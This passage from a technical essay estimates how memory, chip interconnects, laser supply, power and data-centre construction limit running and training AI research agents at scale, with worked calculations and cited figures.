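The Vera Rubin NVL72 is a rack of 72 processors that share 20.7 terabytes of HBM and can read 1,400 terabytes a second from it, according to Nvidia's specification. Suppose it runs a model with a trillion weights for agents with 100,000 tokens of context each. At two bytes per weight, the model fills 2 terabytes. If the cache takes as much space per token as Llama's, each agent needs 0.0516 terabytes, so the rack has room for (20.7 − 2) ÷ 0.0516, or about 362 agents.

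The other rows of the table add three changes in turn. The first is to store each weight in half a byte. The second is to replace Llama's cache with the compressed one that the Chinese company DeepSeek uses in its V3 model, which takes 70 kilobytes per token. The third is to store that cache at one byte per number instead of two.

| Version | Weights | Cache per agent | Agents at once | Tokens per second, all agents |
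|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights, Llama-style cache | 2 TB | 51.6 GB | 362 | 24,000 |
| 4-bit weights, Llama-style cache | 0.5 TB | 51.6 GB | 391 | 26,000 |
| 4-bit weights, compressed cache | 0.5 TB | 7.0 GB | 2,870 | 194,000 |
| 4-bit weights, compressed 8-bit cache | 0.5 TB | 3.5 GB | 5,750 | 389,000 |

Each agent gets at most 68 tokens a second in every row. When the memory is full, the processors have to read all 20.7 terabytes to give every agent one token, and they can do that only 68 times a second.

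A developer that wants faster agents can run fewer of them. With the setup in the last row, 500 agents could each write up to 620 tokens a second, nine times as fast as when 5,750 run at once. Their combined output would be only a fifth lower. Running a single agent would waste most of the hardware, because it could write at most about 2,800 tokens a second, less than 1% of what the full rack can produce.

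Real hardware falls well short of these limits. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) fitted similar formulas to 111 test runs and found that the processors achieved about 30% of their rated memory bandwidth. At that efficiency, each agent on a full Vera Rubin rack would write about 20 tokens a second, still much faster than a person types. Epoch AI also found a fixed delay of about five milliseconds per step, which would limit even a lone agent to 200 steps a second. Better hardware may not shorten this delay much, because SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports that memory latency (the wait before data starts to arrive) has not improved from one generation of processors to the next. Software can help, though. TileRT, a program that runs the whole calculation as one continuous job, reached about 500 tokens a second for each user on a single server.

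According to Nvidia's specification, a 100-megawatt data centre holds 40,000 of these processors, or about 555 racks. Those racks could hold roughly 200,000 agents with the first setup in the table and 3.2 million with the last. Even the lower figure is within Eth and Davidson's range for how many copies of a frontier model its training hardware could run.

### What tests have measured

Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays recorded sessions of coding agents and adds more agents until they slow down too much. The contexts average about 27,000 tokens and reach 131,000. The first round included the GB300 NVL72, an earlier Nvidia rack with as much HBM as the Vera Rubin but less than half the bandwidth. It ran 57.5 agents per processor, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*.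 That is about 4,100 agents per rack, all using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights. Nvidia's older H200 ran 1.4 agents per processor.

The memory left after loading the model explains more of the 41-fold gap than total memory does, since a GB300 processor has only about twice as much memory as an H200. DeepSeek V4 Pro's weights take 0.8 terabytes at four bits each. Eight H200s have 1.13 terabytes in total, which leaves 41 gigabytes per processor for caches, while the GB300 rack has 276 gigabytes per processor left. Faster memory, faster links and better tuning presumably account for the rest of the gap. Nvidia tuned the GB300's software, whereas Artificial Analysis set up the H200 system and warns that its performance may have more room to improve.

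Extra memory doesn't always improve performance per dollar. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, a server with 50% more HBM than another cached 43 million tokens, compared with 22 million, while both served 384 agents. SemiAnalysis found their performance quite similar after adjusting for server cost.

Arithmetic can also become the limit before memory does. Epoch AI estimates that this happens at about 870 simultaneous requests on a GB200 rack if each has 8,000 tokens of input, but at only 130 if each has 25,000. That estimate assumes the processors compute every input from scratch. Coding agents mostly return to text that is already in the cache, and *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) puts the share they can reuse at over 95%. Discarding caches to make room for more agents would therefore require a lot of extra arithmetic later.

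### How to fit in more agents

**Lower precision** means storing each number in fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so the weights become less exact, though engineers limit the damage by giving each small group of weights its own scale. Developers already serve large models such as Kimi K2.6 with 4-bit weights. Going further would help little on a big rack, where the caches fill most of the memory. In the example, cutting the weights from 16 bits to four made room for only 29 more agents. On a small server, the same saving can decide whether the model fits at all. Halving the precision of the cache helps much more, nearly doubling the number of agents. Zhao and colleagues say that this kind of compression has little effect on quality, but caches are already at eight bits, and some are lower, so only a few halvings are left.

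**Cache compression** has produced the largest savings so far. Llama has 128 heads that look things up in each layer, but groups of 16 share the same keys and values. Without that sharing, its cache would take about 8 megabytes per token instead of half a megabyte. DeepSeek's method, called multi-head latent attention, instead stores one short list of 576 numbers per layer, from which the model can reconstruct the keys and values. Zhao and colleagues compare the results across three models:

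| Model | Cache per token |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 328 KB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 516 KB |

Only part of the sevenfold difference between DeepSeek-V3 and Llama comes from the method. Llama has 126 layers and DeepSeek-V3 has 61, which accounts for a factor of 2.1. The remaining factor of 3.6 comes from the method, which reduces how many numbers DeepSeek-V3 stores per layer.

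Developers have to build the compression in when they train the model, and Epoch AI calculates that it roughly quadruples the arithmetic needed to look things up in the cache. It is unclear how much further developers can compress the cache. The text of a 100,000-token context takes up only about 400 kilobytes, nearly 9,000 times less than the smallest cache in the example, so no limit is obviously close. But the cache holds what the model has computed about the text as well as the words. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, a 2026 review of these methods, lists gaps in how researchers evaluate them among the field's open problems, so claims that a method does not reduce quality deserve some caution.

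With sparse attention, a model reads only the parts of its context that seem most relevant. If it read 2% of each cache, the full rack in the example would read about 0.9 terabytes per step instead of 20.7. That makes agents faster, but it doesn't make room for more of them unless the system also deletes the parts it skips. Deleting everything except the most recent text saves space, but Zhao and colleagues warn that it harms reasoning over long contexts. Some newer designs keep a record of fixed size however long the text gets. They could save the most memory, but they risk losing details the agent later needs.

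Mixture-of-experts models divide most of their weights into groups, called experts, and use only a few experts for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion for each token, so training it takes about a tenth as much arithmetic per token as training Llama 3.1 405B. The design doesn't save memory, because any token might use any expert, so all of them have to stay loaded. When a large batch of agents runs together, their tokens use nearly all the experts at every step, so the processors still have to read most of the weights.

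When a model's experts are spread over many processors, the speed of the links between processors can limit how fast the model generates text. Zhao and colleagues calculate that links carrying 50 gigabytes a second would limit DeepSeek-V3 to 67 tokens a second per user. With the 900-gigabyte-a-second links inside an Nvidia rack, the theoretical limit is about 1,200 tokens a second.

Speculative decoding uses a small, fast model to guess the next few tokens, which the main model then checks in a single pass. Quality should not suffer, because the main model rejects wrong guesses. Epoch AI estimates that the technique triples writing speed and makes the whole process, including reading the input, 1.6 to 2 times as productive. The gain can be far larger when users want fast answers. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) reports that, at 150 tokens a second per user, a version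 of the technique cut the cost of a million tokens from about $2.35 to $0.11, with no measurable loss on a test of school mathematics. But speculative decoding doesn't shrink the cache, and it can't speed up text that the small model fails to predict.

### Other kinds of memory

Agents spend much of their time waiting, for example while a program they wrote runs. Their caches don't need to stay in HBM during the wait. The Vera Rubin rack's general-purpose processors can also have up to 54 terabytes of LPDDR5X, a cheaper type of memory common in phones and laptops. That could hold the caches of about 15,000 waiting agents at 3.5 gigabytes each, and moving a cache back into HBM would take a few milliseconds.

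The connection to ordinary memory carries data at less than a twentieth of HBM's speed, which is too slow for agents that are writing. Storing a cache there saves wafers, because HBM uses nearly three times as much wafer per bit, but the shortage still applies because ordinary memory is also DRAM from the same three manufacturers. Nvidia has also decided to halve the ordinary memory in its Vera Rubin modules, which leaves less room for caches. Flash storage is even cheaper and slower, and Hashrate Index describes an Nvidia system that uses it for caches.

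Static random-access memory (SRAM) sits on the processor chip and is much faster than HBM, but takes up far more space per bit. Nvidia's Groq 3 chip relies on SRAM and has only about 500 megabytes of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. The 4-bit model in the example would need 1,000 of these chips for its weights alone, and each agent's cache would fill seven more. Nvidia therefore sells the chips for use alongside processors with HBM. The Groq chips could make agents much faster, but chipmakers produce SRAM in processor factories, so replacing HBM with it at scale would move the shortage to those factories.

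Hardware designed for agents has already increased the world's capacity to run them. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that this capacity grew 4.6-fold while raw processing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The 4.6-fold estimate accounts for memory and the links between chips.

### The falling cost of a result

The cost of reaching a given score on a test reflects all these savings and the benefits of better-trained models. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, find that this cost has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question. Costs fall about 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a score, but only about fivefold a year two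 years later.

Software accounts for only part of the fall in prices, because prices also fall when chips improve and when competition lowers profits. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to separate these causes by looking at openly available models, which many companies compete to serve, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. It estimated the gain from better algorithms at about threefold a year. If that rate also applies to Roodman and Bye's data, everything else contributed a factor of about 4.3.

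Software's share could be larger. Roodman and Bye say that the cost of a given score has fallen six times as fast as the price of compute. If they are comparing annual rates, cheaper compute explains only about a 1.5-fold fall each year, which leaves up to 8.5-fold for software and lower profits together. A threefold to eightfold annual fall from software seems reasonable, but the lower end is better supported because it comes from an attempt to remove the other causes.

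Even a threefold gain is large next to the 50% to 60% by which TrendForce expects HBM shipments to grow in 2027. But a fall in cost doesn't necessarily save a proportional amount of memory. A smaller model that gets the same score frees memory for more agents, while better scheduling mostly saves time. Test scores are also an imperfect guide to research ability. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) adjusted the prices of thousands of models for quality and found that they fell by only about half each year. Excluding tests whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the estimated rate by two thirds.

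### Where the savings go

Sceptics can reply, with good evidence, that developers use such savings for larger models and longer contexts, so the number of agents hardly grows. *FengHuang* (2025) notes that DeepSeek-V3 needs nearly twice as much memory as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, even though it stores each weight in half the space. The largest open models have since grown to 1.6 trillion weights for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, and SemiAnalysis now tests hardware with contexts of a million tokens. Zhu found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, used more tokens as each token got cheaper.

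Suppose the rack in the worked example runs a model with 2.8 trillion 4-bit weights for agents with a million tokens of context, and the cache still takes 35 kilobytes per token. The number of agents that fit then drops from 5,750 to about 550, not far above the 362 that fit before any of the savings.

Customer demand can also use up savings. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them with a fixed model was growing 3.4-fold. However, Fortune (2026) reported in September that falling prices had not caused a surge in demand for the best models, and that spending was splitting between a few technology companies that buy those models and a wider economy that uses cheaper ones.

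For AI research, the reply is right about the number of agents but doesn't show that the savings are lost. A developer that can run either 5,750 agents or 550 that are more capable will presumably choose whichever group does more research. If it chooses the larger model, the savings go toward better researchers instead of more of them. The reply would be stronger if larger models and longer contexts were needed just to maintain the same rate of progress, as they might be if ideas keep getting harder to find.

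The choice of model also greatly affects estimates of how many agents the world's hardware could run. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used projected HBM shipments from 2025 to 2027 to estimate how many processors manufacturers could build and how many agents those could run. They estimated tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the best models, or about 1.9 billion using DeepSeek V4 Pro. Most of that hardware will serve customers or do other work, and delays in building data centres could keep some of it out of use. But AI research employs so few people that a small fraction of the hardware could run far more agents than there are human researchers.

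Memory would tightly limit the number of AI researchers only if each one needed far more of it than today's agents do. For memory to limit a 100-megawatt data centre of Vera Rubin racks to 1,000 agents, each agent would have to use about 11 terabytes, more than 3,000 times the smallest cache in the example.

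## Whether links between chips limit training

A single rack can run thousands of agents, but training the model behind them takes many racks working in sync. The links between those racks could limit training in two ways. In a large enough training run, processors might spend so long exchanging data that adding more of them would hardly help, however good the network. Or manufacturers might not make enough lasers, transceivers and switches. In late 2026 these parts are already scarce, but the largest training runs are still well below the size at which exchanging data would seriously slow them down.

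### Four ways to divide a training run

Engineers divide the work among processors in four ways, which differ in what the processors have to send each other, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*.

| Method | What each processor or group gets | What it sends | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A copy of the model and a share of the text | Corrections to the weights | Once per training step |
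| Pipeline parallelism | Some of the layers | Results for each token, to the next group of layers | At each boundary between groups |
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of each weight matrix | Partial results of a multiplication | After every one or two multiplications |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts in each layer | Results for each token, to the right expert and back | In every layer that has experts |

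Data parallelism sends a lot of data, but only once per step. To combine the corrections, each copy of the model must receive about two numbers for every weight, one while the processors add up the corrections and one while they pass the totals back. If the model has 5 trillion weights and each number takes two bytes, each copy receives 20 terabytes a step. If each copy occupies 10,000 processors, and each processor receives 50 gigabytes a second, the exchange takes 0.04 seconds.

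Pipeline parallelism sends much less data, but it can leave processors idle. If a batch of text passes whole through eight groups of layers, the processors for seven of the groups are idle at any moment. Engineers therefore split the batch into pieces that follow one another through the model. With 32 pieces, the idle share of processor time falls from 88% to 18%, and newer schedules remove nearly all idle time.

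Tensor parallelism requires processors to exchange data so often that engineers use it only over the fastest links, inside a server or rack. Combining the methods keeps total traffic down, because each method's traffic grows with the number of ways it splits the work, while the number of processors is the product of all the splits. Falcon-180B's developers, for example, used 4,096 processors by splitting the text 64 ways, the layers eight ways and the matrices eight ways.

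### Why adding processors eventually stops helping

Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step corrected, so the steps have to happen one after another. Their number is:

steps = training tokens ÷ tokens per step

A training run on 10^14 tokens, with 10^8 tokens in each step, takes 10^6 steps. To finish in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, each step can last at most 7.8 seconds. A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per weight, which gives a model with 5 trillion weights. At six calculations per weight per token, the run would take about 3×10^27 calculations.

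Suppose the processors spend 7 of the step's 7.8 seconds on arithmetic, which they can divide among themselves, and 0.8 seconds waiting for data, which adding processors doesn't shorten. Ten times as many processors would cut the step to 1.5 seconds, making it about five times as fast. A hundred times as many would make it only about nine times as fast, and no number of processors could get it below 0.8 seconds.

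The wait has a lower limit because a model's layers also have to run in order, first forwards to make predictions and then backwards to calculate corrections. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, each layer has two matrix multiplications in each direction, and each multiplication takes at least about nine microseconds because of delays (latency) on the chip and in the network. For a model with 120 layers, that adds up to 4.3 milliseconds a step. The 7.8-second step is about 1,800 times as long, so latency doesn't limit a run of this size.

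Bandwidth, the amount of data that links can carry per second, becomes a problem much sooner than latency but is easier to deal with. Extra processors bring extra links, so they still speed up a cluster limited by bandwidth, though less than proportionally, whereas they don't speed up a cluster limited by latency at all.

Developers can also take fewer, longer steps by putting more text in each. This works only up to a point, called the critical batch size. Each step estimates which way to change the weights, and more text makes the estimate more accurate, but eventually it is accurate enough. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula for how much a step improves the model:

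improvement = maximum improvement ÷ (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)

At the critical size, a step achieves half of the maximum improvement. With four times as much text, it achieves 80%, so the developer does four times the arithmetic for 1.6 times the improvement. The critical size grows as models get better, because detecting the remaining errors takes more text.

The example's 10^8 tokens per step is optimistic but reasonable. A scaling law from Zhang and colleagues, which Epoch AI cites, gives about 67 million for a run on 10^14 tokens. With only 4 million tokens per step, about what GPT-3's developers used, the run would need 25 million steps of 0.31 seconds each, and each step would still be 72 times as long as the minimum delay.

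### Estimates of the largest possible run

Erdil, who also argued that hardware would limit a software explosion, and Schneider-Joseph built a simulation that searches for the fastest way to divide a training run among a given number of processors. They assumed H100s in servers of eight, a three-month run and 20 tokens per weight. In runs of up to about 2×10^28 calculations, each processor stayed at least 80% as productive as one working alone. Larger runs were increasingly inefficient, and latency made runs past about 2×10^31 calculations impossible.

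The upper limit follows from the time available for each step:

weights ≤ training time × tokens per step ÷ (80 × layers × delay)

The 80 is 20 tokens per weight multiplied by four multiplications per layer. With a batch size of 4 million tokens per step, 120 layers and a nine-microsecond delay, the largest model has about 400 trillion weights. Because a larger model also trains on more text, the number of calculations in a run rises with the square of the number of weights. Doubling the batch size, halving the delay or halving the number of layers therefore allows a run with four times as many calculations.

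This sensitivity makes both limits very approximate. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say their simpler formulas could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. They assume batch size and the number of layers grow at similar rates as models get larger, so the two effects roughly cancel. They also don't account for broken processors, which makes the limits somewhat too high.

Today's largest runs are about 20 times smaller than the lower limit. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 calculations to train, according to Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale*. A comment on *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 forum post, gives a similar figure for Anthropic's Mythos, assuming that 200,000 H100s or their equivalent ran for three months at 40% of peak speed.

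Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, developers would reach the lower limit of 2×10^28 FLOP in about two years, around late 2028, and the latency limit in about six. In 2024, Epoch AI expected them to reach the lower limit in roughly three years, but its own growth rates implied closer to four, which also gives late 2028.

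The necessary hardware may exist a little earlier. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be capable of more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. Training GPT-4 took about 2.1×10^25 calculations, so the whole site could do about 1.4×10^28 in three months.

Networks have improved since the 2024 estimate. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated how far better hardware would raise the lower limit:

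| Network of H100s | Largest efficient run (calculations) |
|---|---|
| As sold in 2024 | 2×10^28 |
| All delays cut tenfold | 1×10^29 |
| The fast links inside a server extended to every processor | 4×10^29 |
| Both changes | 5×10^31 |
| Delays cut tenfold and unlimited network bandwidth | 9×10^31 |

Racks that join 72 processors by fast links partly achieve what the third row describes. But newer processors also calculate faster, which lowers the limit if memory and links don't keep up. This has already happened once, when the limit for the H100 came out slightly below that of its predecessor, the A100. Latency is the hardest part to improve, and Epoch AI found that it had improved more slowly since 2017 than any other important measure of hardware performance.

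Training runs may become too expensive before latency limits their size. At September 2024 chip rental prices, a run of 10^30 calculations would have cost over a trillion dollars.

### Shorter runs

A fast intelligence explosion would tighten these limits, because developers would want to train each new model in less time. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas, the largest efficient run is proportional to the square of the training time. If a three-month run can reach 2×10^28 calculations, a one-month run can reach only about 2×10^27, and a one-week run about 10^26, roughly a tenth of what it took to train GPT-6 Astra.

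Eth and Davidson give the example of a developer that makes each run a third as long as the last. Each new run would need a third as many physical calculations, but the limit would fall to a ninth of its previous level. A developer that started with GPT-6 Astra's run, which was at a twentieth of the limit, could shorten it this way twice. The third cut would bring the run down to just over three days and take it past the limit, and the developer's processors would begin to waste a lot of time. This supports Ord's view that developers would eventually be unable to keep shortening the loop.

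Lengthening a run from three months to nine would raise the limit ninefold, to about 2×10^29. In *Longest training run*, Epoch AI finds economic reasons not to go much beyond nine months, and expects frontier runs to reach that length by around 2027. After that, growth would have to come from more processors or more clusters working together.

### Larger batches and less frequent exchanges

Larger batches look like the most promising way to raise the limits without new hardware. Epoch AI finds that efficiency begins to fall at about 3×10^30 calculations instead of 2×10^28 under Zhang and colleagues' scaling law. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph get 3×10^33 with a more favourable law from DeepSeek, though they consider that rather optimistic. Epoch AI suspects that the leading companies have better, unpublished measurements of the critical batch size. Models with fewer, wider layers would help too,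 but there is little research on how much worse they would perform.

Another approach is to spread a run over several clusters, which is already common. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as examples. Each site would usually get its own copy of the model, since data parallelism needs only one exchange per step. If two sites trained the 5-trillion-weight model from the earlier example, each would have to receive 10 terabytes every 7.8 seconds, or about 10 terabits a second. Thirteen of the fastest ports on current switches could carry that. A signal takes only about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through fibre, which hardly matters once per step. Tensor parallelism would incur that delay hundreds of times per step, so it has to stay within one site.

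In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that sites across the United States could together support training runs of 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 calculations by 2030, if the links between the sites had enough bandwidth.

DiLoCo, a training method from Google DeepMind, greatly reduces the bandwidth needed between groups of processors. Each group, called a learner, trains its own copy of the model on different text. After a set number of steps, each learner calculates how much its weights have changed since the last exchange. The system averages these changes, uses the average to update a shared model and sends the updated model back to every learner. Exchanging changes every 100 steps instead of every step cuts the total traffic between learners about 100-fold.

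Google's latest version, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), divides the model into 24 fragments and sends one at each step, so the links carry a steady flow instead of occasional bursts. A central program merges the fragments from whichever learners are ready, so one broken or slow learner doesn't hold up the others. This version used about a hundredth of the bandwidth of standard training. In the two-site example, the same reduction would cut traffic to about 100 gigabits a second, an eighth of what a single fast port can carry.

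The saving barely affected quality. Douillard and colleagues used both methods to train a model with 5 billion weights on a trillion tokens. The new method averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.8 on image tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for standard training. The team also simulated breakdowns in a cluster of 1.2 million chips, each of which failed once a year on average. Standard training did useful work 58% of the time, compared with 88% for the new method with eight learners. The real experiments used only thousands of chips.

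The method also lets a developer add processors that are available only part of the time. In one test, the team quadrupled the number of learners for part of a run, as a company might do overnight when it has fewer customers to serve. This cut training time by 38%, compared with 20% for standard training. Learners can also use different generations of chip, so older hardware stays useful longer.

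These results come from small models. The trillion-token run took about 3×10^22 calculations, some 30,000 times fewer than GPT-6 Astra. *DiLoCoX* (2025) proposes a version for models with more than 100 billion weights, which is still far below the frontier. The evidence so far suggests that quality probably won't suffer at larger scales. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites work by Charles and colleagues in which DiLoCo did better relative to standard training as models grew, and sometimes beat it.

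At small scale, exchanging data less often can noticeably worsen a model's predictions. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With two learners, perplexity was 34.1 when they exchanged data at every step, 35.4 when they exchanged it every 128 steps and 36.4 every 512 steps. But with four learners, exchanging every 128 steps gave 33.3, slightly better than exchanging at every step. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats the loss of quality in merging as the method's main limitation and looks for better ways to merge.

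DiLoCo still needs fast links within each learner, because each learner has to hold the whole model, and a frontier model occupies many processors that exchange data constantly. The method also doesn't reduce the number of steps that must happen one after another, so the latency limit remains. Its main benefit is that developers no longer need to fit a giant run into one place with one very fast network.

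### The shortage of lasers

Copper cables work only over short distances at these speeds, so most links between racks use light. A plug-in module called a transceiver at each end of an optical fibre converts electrical signals to light and back. Switches direct the traffic between fibres. The light comes from lasers made of indium phosphide. Silicon can guide and split light but can't emit it efficiently, so the optical products of Nvidia, Broadcom, Marvell and Cisco all need indium phosphide lasers, according to Xu's article *InP Shortage Will Be Worse Than Memory* on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

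Two American companies, Lumentum and Coherent, hold most of the world's capacity to make indium phosphide devices, as James (2026) reports in *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material*. Nvidia invested $2 billion in each of them in March 2026. By that summer, Lumentum's five indium phosphide factories were shipping over 30% less than customers wanted, and its chief executive, Michael Hurlston, predicted a shortage worse than the one in memory chips.

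In October, Hurlston said that Lumentum had sold all its output until early 2029. The company was about 70% short of near-term demand for some products and expected to be 30% short for others until 2028, Zhang reports in *Lumentum CEO: Optical Devices Sold Out to 2029*. Supply was still very tight in late November, according to Uko (2026) in *Inside the indium phosphide squeeze and the optical boom*.

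Hurlston also said that companies like his need three to five years to build new capacity, at least as long as a memory maker needs for a fab. Adding capacity is difficult partly because most indium phosphide wafers are only two to four inches across. A standard 12-inch silicon wafer has nine times the area of a four-inch one, so laser makers must process many more wafers to get the same area.

Lumentum's record suggests that supply can respond faster than that. It increased capacity at its main plant near Tokyo 12-fold in two years, or about 3.5-fold a year, which is much faster than HBM shipments are growing. This was one plant, and repeating such growth from a larger base would be harder. But laser factories are cheap by the standards of the chip industry. Lumentum plans to invest at least $350 million in that plant and neighbouring facilities, a small fraction of what a memory fab costs,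 and large cloud companies have promised to help pay. Fear of a glut should therefore deter laser makers from expanding less than it does memory makers.

The evidence for the shortage comes mostly from a company that profits from it. Nothing as clear as the jump in DRAM contract prices confirms Hurlston's account, and investors seem to have had doubts. In the month before Xu's article, Lumentum's shares fell by 22% and Coherent's by 38%. But Nvidia buys these parts and had a strong reason to look closely before it invested $4 billion.

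Co-packaged optics could let the same supply of lasers serve more ports. This design puts the optical parts in the same package as the switch chip, replacing plug-in transceivers. Nvidia says its switches of this kind need a quarter as many lasers per port and are 3.5 times as power-efficient. But total demand for lasers will still rise if the number of ports in data centres grows more than fourfold. The design also needs more powerful lasers that shine continuously, which are harder to make. SemiAnalysis singled out this type of laser as especially scarce.

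### One giant run or many small jobs

Only very large training runs need tens of thousands of processors to exchange data every few seconds. Most research compute goes to smaller jobs, many of which could run at the same time with no links between them.

A single rack of 72 processors, each as fast as an H100, can run substantial experiments. At 40% of peak speed, it could train a model with 12 billion weights on 240 billion tokens in a week. It could repeat the standard training of the largest model in Google's DiLoCo study, with 9 billion weights, in about three days. The rack would need to exchange data with the outside only to load the text and save the results.

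Larger experiments need links between racks, but far fewer than a frontier run does. Lee estimated in December 2025 that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 runs of GPT-4's size in a month. Running them side by side would require a fast network only within each of the 23 groups of processors. The largest experiments would still strain the network if experiments had to be nearly as large as frontier models to be useful.

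The research loop also needs a big training run whenever an improvement has to go into a new frontier model. A developer short of optical parts could reserve its best-connected buildings for those runs and put its agents and small experiments, which a slow network would barely affect, in buildings with fewer optical links.

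## Power, construction and the growth of total computing capacity

Data centres need electricity, and the equipment that supplies it can take longer to arrive than the computers. A company can build a very large data centre in under two years, but a gas turbine ordered in mid-2026 may not arrive until 2029 or later.

### From building site to working data centre

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite images and permits to follow construction at 86 sites, and finds that the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years. One of them is OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. Construction there was already under way when OpenAI announced Stargate, its programme of giant data centres, in January 2025. Epoch AI recorded no computing capacity at the site in late June 2025, about 130,000 H100-equivalents in late September, 250,000 in late December and 510,000 in May 2026. The first processors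 were therefore in place within about eight months of the announcement, and capacity reached half a million H100-equivalents about eight months later.

Abilene is a favourable case, because the builders had a head start and developers tend to begin where power is easiest to get. Epoch AI began its record of Meta's Hyperion site in December 2024 and projected the site would still have no working processors two years later. Six Stargate sites in the United States besides Abilene had none when Epoch AI last checked them in early 2026.

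If AI took over AI research tomorrow, data centres begun after that would add almost no computing capacity in the first year, but the many already under construction would continue to open.

### Waiting for electricity

A data centre can take power from the grid or generate its own. To connect to the grid, the developer applies to the local utility, and engineers study whether the existing lines and power stations could supply the data centre at peak demand. If not, somebody has to build more lines or power stations before it can run at full power.

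PJM, the largest American grid operator, covers all or part of 13 states, including Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centres. In November 2026 PJM proposed to study requests from large customers and new power plants together in a one-year review, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. Any construction would come after the review.

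Grid rules for large customers were still changing in late 2026. In June, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) told grid operators to fix how they connect these customers, and one commissioner said FERC would dictate solutions if they failed to (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*). In October, FERC rejected most of a PJM plan to cut power to large customers that hadn't arranged matching new generation. It found that the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

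A data center developer can sometimes connect to the grid sooner by agreeing to use less power when supply is short. Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid* reports that FERC has approved this kind of arrangement, called non-firm service, for large customers of SPP, a grid operator in the central United States. It suits AI research better than most industries because experiments can wait a few hours and Google's newest version of DiLoCo can keep training as processors drop out and rejoin.

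Generating power on site avoids the wait for a grid connection, but gas turbines also have long waits. GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 gigawatts of gas turbines in July 2026 and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Siemens Energy had a backlog of nearly 70 gigawatts and lead times of three years or more (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens' gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). Dividing each backlog by the length of the wait suggests that the two companies together deliver a little under 50 gigawatts a year.

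All the world's AI hardware uses less than that. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated in early 2026 that the AI chips sold so far would draw just over 10 gigawatts, and whole data centres draw about twice as much as their chips. So for now AI needs only part of the turbine makers' output, and a rich developer may be able to buy another customer's place in the queue. Fuel cells, gas engines, and solar panels with batteries come from other factories and may arrive sooner.

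Most sites also need transformers, which convert the high voltage of transmission lines to the lower voltages that buildings use. Penrod reports that Siemens Energy plans to make 50% more of them by 2030. That is growth of only about 11% a year, so AI companies would have to take a growing share of the supply from other buyers.

### Local opposition

Residents are also stopping more projects. American developers cancelled six data centres in 2024, 25 in 2025 and more than 20 in the first three months of 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The research firm Data Center Watch, which also counts delays, found at least 75 affected projects worth more than $130 billion in that quarter, compared with 48 worth $156 billion in all of 2025. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833, Fortune (2026) reported in June.

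These figures overstate the loss of computing capacity, because many delayed projects will still open and a company that is blocked in one town can try another. In Saline, Michigan, residents voted against a $16 billion data centre, but construction began a few weeks later. The technology industry doesn't seem to expect opposition to slow it much. The largest cloud companies were on course to spend over $690 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects*.

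Still, the delays are large enough to matter. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, cost about $35 billion for 1.1 gigawatts. At that price, $130 billion would pay for about 4 gigawatts, a fifth of the power all AI hardware was using at the start of 2026. It also isn't obvious that better AI could shorten delays caused by opposition, because a developer can pay extra for a turbine but can't make a planning board meet more often.

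### More computation per watt

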